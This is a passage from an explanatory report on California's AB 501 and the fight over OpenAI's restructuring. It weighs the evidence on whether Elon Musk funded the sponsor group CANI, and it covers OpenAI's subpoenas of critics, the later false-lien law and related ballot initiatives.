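California's lobbying disclosures could help show whether OpenAI lobbied against the March text. A company that employs lobbyists must report each quarter what it spent and which bills it tried to influence. The March text was in the bill during parts of both the January to March and April to June quarters. If OpenAI's first-quarter report listed AB 501, that would be good evidence of lobbying against the March text, because the only other version in that quarter was the trivial one about signatures. A second-quarter listing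 would be slightly weaker evidence, since the March text was in the bill for only the first days of that quarter, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to care about the aircraft-lien text that replaced it. The reports do not describe individual conversations, so they could neither confirm the call from Altman nor rule it out.

The successive versions of the bill make it hard to believe that Papan only wanted a pause. It seems more likely that she had given up on the provision, at least in this bill, and pressure from OpenAI is a plausible reason. But the evidence for that pressure is a motive, a suggestive date and an anonymous rumour.

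### The false-lien law

On 5 January 2026, Papan replaced the aircraft text with a measure about false liens. A lender who takes a borrower's property as security can file a public notice of the claim, known as a UCC-1 financing statement, with California's Secretary of State. The office generally does not check whether the debt exists. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Lawsuits, liens, and other encumbrances* (2026), people have used such filings to harass judges, candidates and other officials, and one false filing can claim a debt of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

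Papan said that officials in her own district had complained to her about this, according to the Assembly Committee on Banking and Finance's *Lawsuits, liens, and other encumbrances* (2026), an analysis for the January hearing. Her account gives the new subject a local origin with no connection to OpenAI. She may have chosen the aircraft text in April 2025 because she already had a bill about liens in mind, but she doesn't say so in the analysis.

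The final version raises the maximum civil penalty for a false lien from $5,000 to $15,000. The Secretary of State must tell people within 21 days when a financing statement names them as debtors. Someone who thinks the filing is false can swear an affidavit, and the filing office will then terminate the statement after 30 days unless a court stops it. Statements filed by banks and public bodies are exempt from this procedure.

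The bill had no outside sponsor this time, and the committees recorded no organization for or against it. It passed the Assembly 75–0 on 29 January 2026, two days before the deadline for bills left over from 2025, and the Senate 39–0 on 20 August. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 78–0 four days later. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 27 September 2026, and it became Chapter 505 of that year's statutes. The law, which contains nothing from the March text, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

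### A ballot initiative instead

Neither Papan nor any other legislator seems to have reintroduced the ban. By the time AB 501 came back in January 2026, OpenAI had completed its recapitalization, so a new bill could not have stopped it. That Papan apparently didn't reintroduce the ban is therefore only weak evidence that she never meant to.

The closest successor is a ballot initiative, a proposed law that Californians can put directly to voters. Poornima Ramarao, the mother of the late OpenAI employee Suchir Balaji, filed it on 1 December 2025. Ballotpedia (2025) lists CANI as filing it with her. The amended text, Ramarao's *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (2026), defines a "conversion" broadly enough to include any structure in which a research charity keeps control rights over a for-profit company, which has been OpenAI's structure since October 2025.

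Like the March text, the initiative treats a nonprofit's control over a business as a charitable asset in its own right. But the initiative would regulate organizations that have converted, while the March text would have forbidden the conversion. A new seven-member state board would define these organizations' continuing charitable duties, and companies developing advanced AI would need the board's approval before materially expanding what their technology can do. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), Ramarao could begin collecting signatures on 4 February 2026 and had until 3 August to submit 546,651.

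## OpenAI's response and the case for a proxy fight

OpenAI does not seem to have taken a public position on the March text during the ten days it was in the bill. Its first known response to AB 501 came about four weeks after Papan removed the ban, and it concerned the bill's sponsor, CANI. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding CANI, and whether it was Elon Musk.

To call AB 501 a proxy fight is to claim that Musk used a nonprofit, CANI, to attack OpenAI, which he was already suing. That is true only if Musk or people working for him funded or directed CANI's campaign. A shared goal isn't enough, because many of OpenAI's critics had the same goal.

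### The sponsor and its funders

CANI incorporated in January 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that CANI's president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner, lives in New York and teaches people to pass the LSAT, the law school admission test. State filings name Joel Aurora, a lawyer at the prominent firm Nielsen Merksamer, as the agent who receives legal papers for the group.

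Becky Warren, CANI's spokesperson, told POLITICO that CANI was a "grassroots" organization. She said its funders included Lawrence Lessig, who had also signed the open letter for the bill, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in November 2024. She listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell among its supporters. POLITICO's article gives no amounts, and CANI may have had other funders.

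### Musk's interest in the outcome

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued OpenAI in 2024. On 10 February 2025 he and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board turned them down. OpenAI's counterclaims (2025), filed on 9 April, describe this as a "fake takeover bid" meant to disrupt the company. (Papan introduced AB 501 on the day of the bid, but only as a placeholder.)

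In early March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to halt the restructuring while his lawsuit was pending. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she thought it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. She also saw evidence that Musk himself had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. But she took the possible harm to the public seriously enough to offer a trial that fall.

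The March text appeared about three weeks after her ruling. Musk had failed to get a court to stop the restructuring, and a law would have been another way to stop it.

### From a letter to a complaint

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI who had been Governor Newsom's chief of staff, wrote to CANI in the spring of 2025. POLITICO reported the letter on 1 May. She said several of CANI's public positions "echo themes and language" in Musk's efforts against OpenAI, and asked whether CANI was affiliated with, or coordinating with, him or anyone else. She also asked CANI to disclose its funding and requested a meeting with Gardner.

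O'Leary accused Musk of running a coordinated campaign against OpenAI, but she only asked whether CANI was part of it. Warren answered, "the coalition is not funded by Elon Musk". That denies funding but doesn't rule out coordination, although Warren also said that CANI was "not a Musk group" and that OpenAI was trying to distract people.

By early July, OpenAI had tried to subpoena CANI about its funding and any connection to Musk. It then complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the state's lobbying disclosure rules. In the complaint, dated 7 July 2025, O'Leary alleged "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act", the law that contains those rules, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). BlockBeats' *OpenAI is accused of having ties to Musk and violating lobbying rules* (2025), whose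 headline muddles who accused whom, gives two specific allegations:

- CANI had failed to report payments for lobbying on AB 501.
- The person named as responsible for CANI might be fictitious.

Gardner exists and has answered a reporter's questions, so the second allegation presumably meant he ran CANI in name only. OpenAI called him a "prop" used to hide the identity of one of its opponents.

Newsmax and BlockBeats both summarized POLITICO's report, but they described OpenAI's claims about Musk differently. Newsmax wrote that OpenAI accused CANI of hidden ties to him, while BlockBeats wrote only that OpenAI again raised questions about the relationship.

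Warren said on 10 July that CANI had not yet received the complaint. The FPPC does not seem to have announced a decision on it. A decision might not reveal much about whether Musk funded CANI, because the group could have followed or broken the reporting rules whether its money came from Lessig or Musk.

### Tesla Place

OpenAI also found that Gardner lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which seemed to suggest a link to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the San Francisco Standard tracked down the owners, an elderly couple. They said they had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it. Gardner also told the Standard that the name came from a street and had nothing to do with Musk.

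O'Leary defended the inquiries, saying that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether their backers owned stakes in its competitors. Those competitors could include Meta, so OpenAI's suspicions by this point extended well beyond Musk. On a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, a company representative reportedly suggested that OpenAI's competitors were funding them and asked them to "reveal themselves".

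### Subpoenas to other critics

OpenAI subpoenaed CANI and at least six other nonprofits, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). One of the others was the San Francisco Foundation, which had led the April petition to Bonta. The best documented case is Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. Encode had filed a court brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was also working on SB 53, a California bill that required large AI companies to be more transparent about safety.

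Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, made the dispute public on 10 October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that he accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. A sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to it, and that he would have seen a case for good faith if OpenAI had asked only about Musk's ties to the group.

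The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces all nine requests. Six concern Musk, his supposed allies or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three have no such limit:

- the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents about SB 53 or how it might affect OpenAI

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the litigation by filing its brief, and that its funding was not fully public. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk and thought this raised fair questions about who was behind it. He said that subpoenas were routine, that process servers were often off-duty deputies, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He described the demand for "all" documents on SB 53 as standard wording that lawyers on both sides negotiate down.

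Kwon is right that lawyers often start with broad requests. But Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to Encode's formal objection, which suggests there was little negotiation. Kwon's explanation is also less convincing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, got a similar subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. Neither he nor his group had taken part in the lawsuit. Kwon answered that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised the same questions about funding and coordination.

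Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk was not paying him. But he argued that OpenAI had, in practice, demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. Mowshowitz, who is very hostile to OpenAI's handling of this, thought a few of the requests to Encode were reasonable but the one about SB 53 was indefensible.

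These subpoenas weaken OpenAI's case against CANI a little. The company suspected a hidden competitor behind a range of groups, including a large community foundation, so its suspicion of CANI is weak evidence on its own.

### The evidence for a link to Musk

The claim that CANI was a front for Musk came from OpenAI, and no reporter or public agency seems to have confirmed it. POLITICO wrote in May 2025 that, apart from OpenAI's suggestions, there were "no other definite indications" of a link.

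O'Leary was right that CANI's arguments resembled Musk's, but both followed from OpenAI's status as a charity. The obvious legal objection to its plan was that charitable assets must stay with charitable purposes. Public Citizen had been making this argument to California's attorney general since January 2024, before Musk first sued. The signers of the open letter to Bonta and Jennings also wanted roughly what the March text would have achieved. The resemblance is weak evidence of a proxy fight unless CANI copied distinctive wording from Musk's court filings, and O'Leary's published remarks don't identify any.

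CANI's timing fits the ordinary explanation at least as well as it fits the proxy reading. OpenAI published its plan at the end of December 2024, so its opponents had good reason to organize in January, and California's legislature takes up new bills in the spring.

CANI's incomplete account of its funding is the best point in OpenAI's favor. Within about three months of incorporating, the group had a well-known law firm, a spokesperson and a bill in the legislature, and its president was a test-preparation teacher on the other side of the country. Someone paid for at least part of this, and Warren's word is the only evidence of who it was. A tax return might not have identified the donors, since the public versions of nonprofits' returns usually leave out their names. But a group doesn't need a billionaire to hire a lawyer and a spokesperson, and Lessig and the Balaji family may have been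 able to afford them.

Both named funders had some connection to Musk's side. Lessig represented twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, Fortune reported in April 2025. Balaji's family had appealed to Musk to look further into Balaji's death, which they believe was murder, although the police found otherwise. Musk has publicly questioned whether it was suicide. But each funder also had an independent reason to oppose OpenAI. Lessig had supported protections for AI whistleblowers, and the Balajis' son had been a whistleblower himself.

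The March text also fits poorly with Musk's bid. His group had offered $97.4 billion, and the text limited transfers to any one buyer to $100 million. If Musk was behind the bill and really wanted to buy OpenAI, he was backing a law that would have blocked his own purchase. OpenAI could reply that the bid was fake and that he only wanted to obstruct a competitor, in which case the bill would have suited him well.

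OpenAI was also in a good position to find proof, because Musk was its opponent in court and it could demand documents from him as well as from the nonprofits. Kwon said in October 2025 that this stage of the case had closed and that Encode had not answered most of OpenAI's questions. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any finding that connects Musk to CANI. It had a strong reason to publish one if it could, though court rules may have kept some documents confidential.

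It seems unlikely that Musk was behind CANI. He had a motive, and CANI had not fully explained its funding, but the same could be said of many advocacy groups that oppose a company with rich rivals.

### The 2026 trial

OpenAI also continued to accuse Musk directly. On 6 April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk in his attempts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, relied on reporting in the New Yorker when he told The Sacramento Bee (2026) that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had coordinated to undermine the company. Even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that either man had paid for CANI.

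The trial began a few weeks later. KQED's *How to Unscramble an Omelet in Silicon Valley* explains that Musk's lawyers had dropped his claims of personal fraud just before it, leaving unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that Musk had known all along that the lab would have to outgrow its nonprofit structure, and that he had even proposed folding it into Tesla. The jury threw out his lawsuit, ArcaMax reported. Neither remaining claim depended on who had funded CANI, so the verdict doesn't settle who did.

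### The ballot initiatives

Alexander Oldham, from the East Bay, filed two ballot initiatives on AI companies' public commitments the same day that Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, filed hers.

Ramarao's initiative is openly connected to CANI. Ballotpedia lists CANI as her co-filer, and her family was among its funders. According to Ballotpedia, the initiative as first filed would have created a state board with the power to reverse nonprofits' conversions to for-profits going back to 1 January 2024. That would have put OpenAI's completed recapitalization at risk.

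Parts of the amended version that Ramarao submitted in January 2026 read like a reply to Bonta's settlement with OpenAI. It would give agreements with the Attorney General the force of law and allow private parties to help enforce charities' duties. Bonta's official summary, *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), adds that a nonprofit controlling a converted company would have to appoint independent directors. The initiative defines "independent" to exclude anyone who has served on the company's board in the past three years, which would have ruled out nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors in September 2026.

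The initiative would also hold organizations to their founding documents and public statements about benefiting humanity. Some supporters of AB 501 had wrongly thought the March text would do this.

The signatures Ramarao needed would have cost about $8.2 million at the 2024 average of $15.08 each. The campaign published an open letter asking for money from "Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Vitalik Buterin, Jeff Bezos" and other wealthy people. The letter shows that the campaign was willing to take Musk's money, but publishing it would be strange if he were already secretly paying. It came months after AB 501, so it is only indirect evidence about who funded CANI in the spring of 2025.

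Ramarao also had little time. To reach the November 2026 ballot, an initiative needed its signatures verified by 25 June, and the state suggested submitting them by 17 April, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. She could not start collecting until 4 February, about ten weeks before the suggested date. The initiative does not seem to have qualified for that ballot.

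One of Oldham's measures would have created a state commission to oversee AI companies with a declared public benefit, and the other would have created one to oversee companies building the most advanced AI. The California Secretary of State cleared both for signature collection. The first was estimated to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would generally have covered, and the estimate for the second was similar.

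Oldham had no experience of political campaigns, and OpenAI looked into him. It found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, another of its competitors. It also found that his mother was a friend of Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI, and that she had once invested with him. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the FPPC to investigate and questioned whether Oldham had ties to CANI. Oldham said he had never heard of CANI, had met Ravine a few times about ten years earlier and was not close to his stepsister. He said he had written the measures himself, with help from chatbots, to raise awareness. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them.

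He withdrew both measures in late February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". The main published evidence linking him to CANI is their shared filing date, which proves little. Those OpenAI was now pointing to also had no obvious connection to Musk. Anthropic competes with Musk's company as well as with OpenAI, and Ravine had his own grievance.
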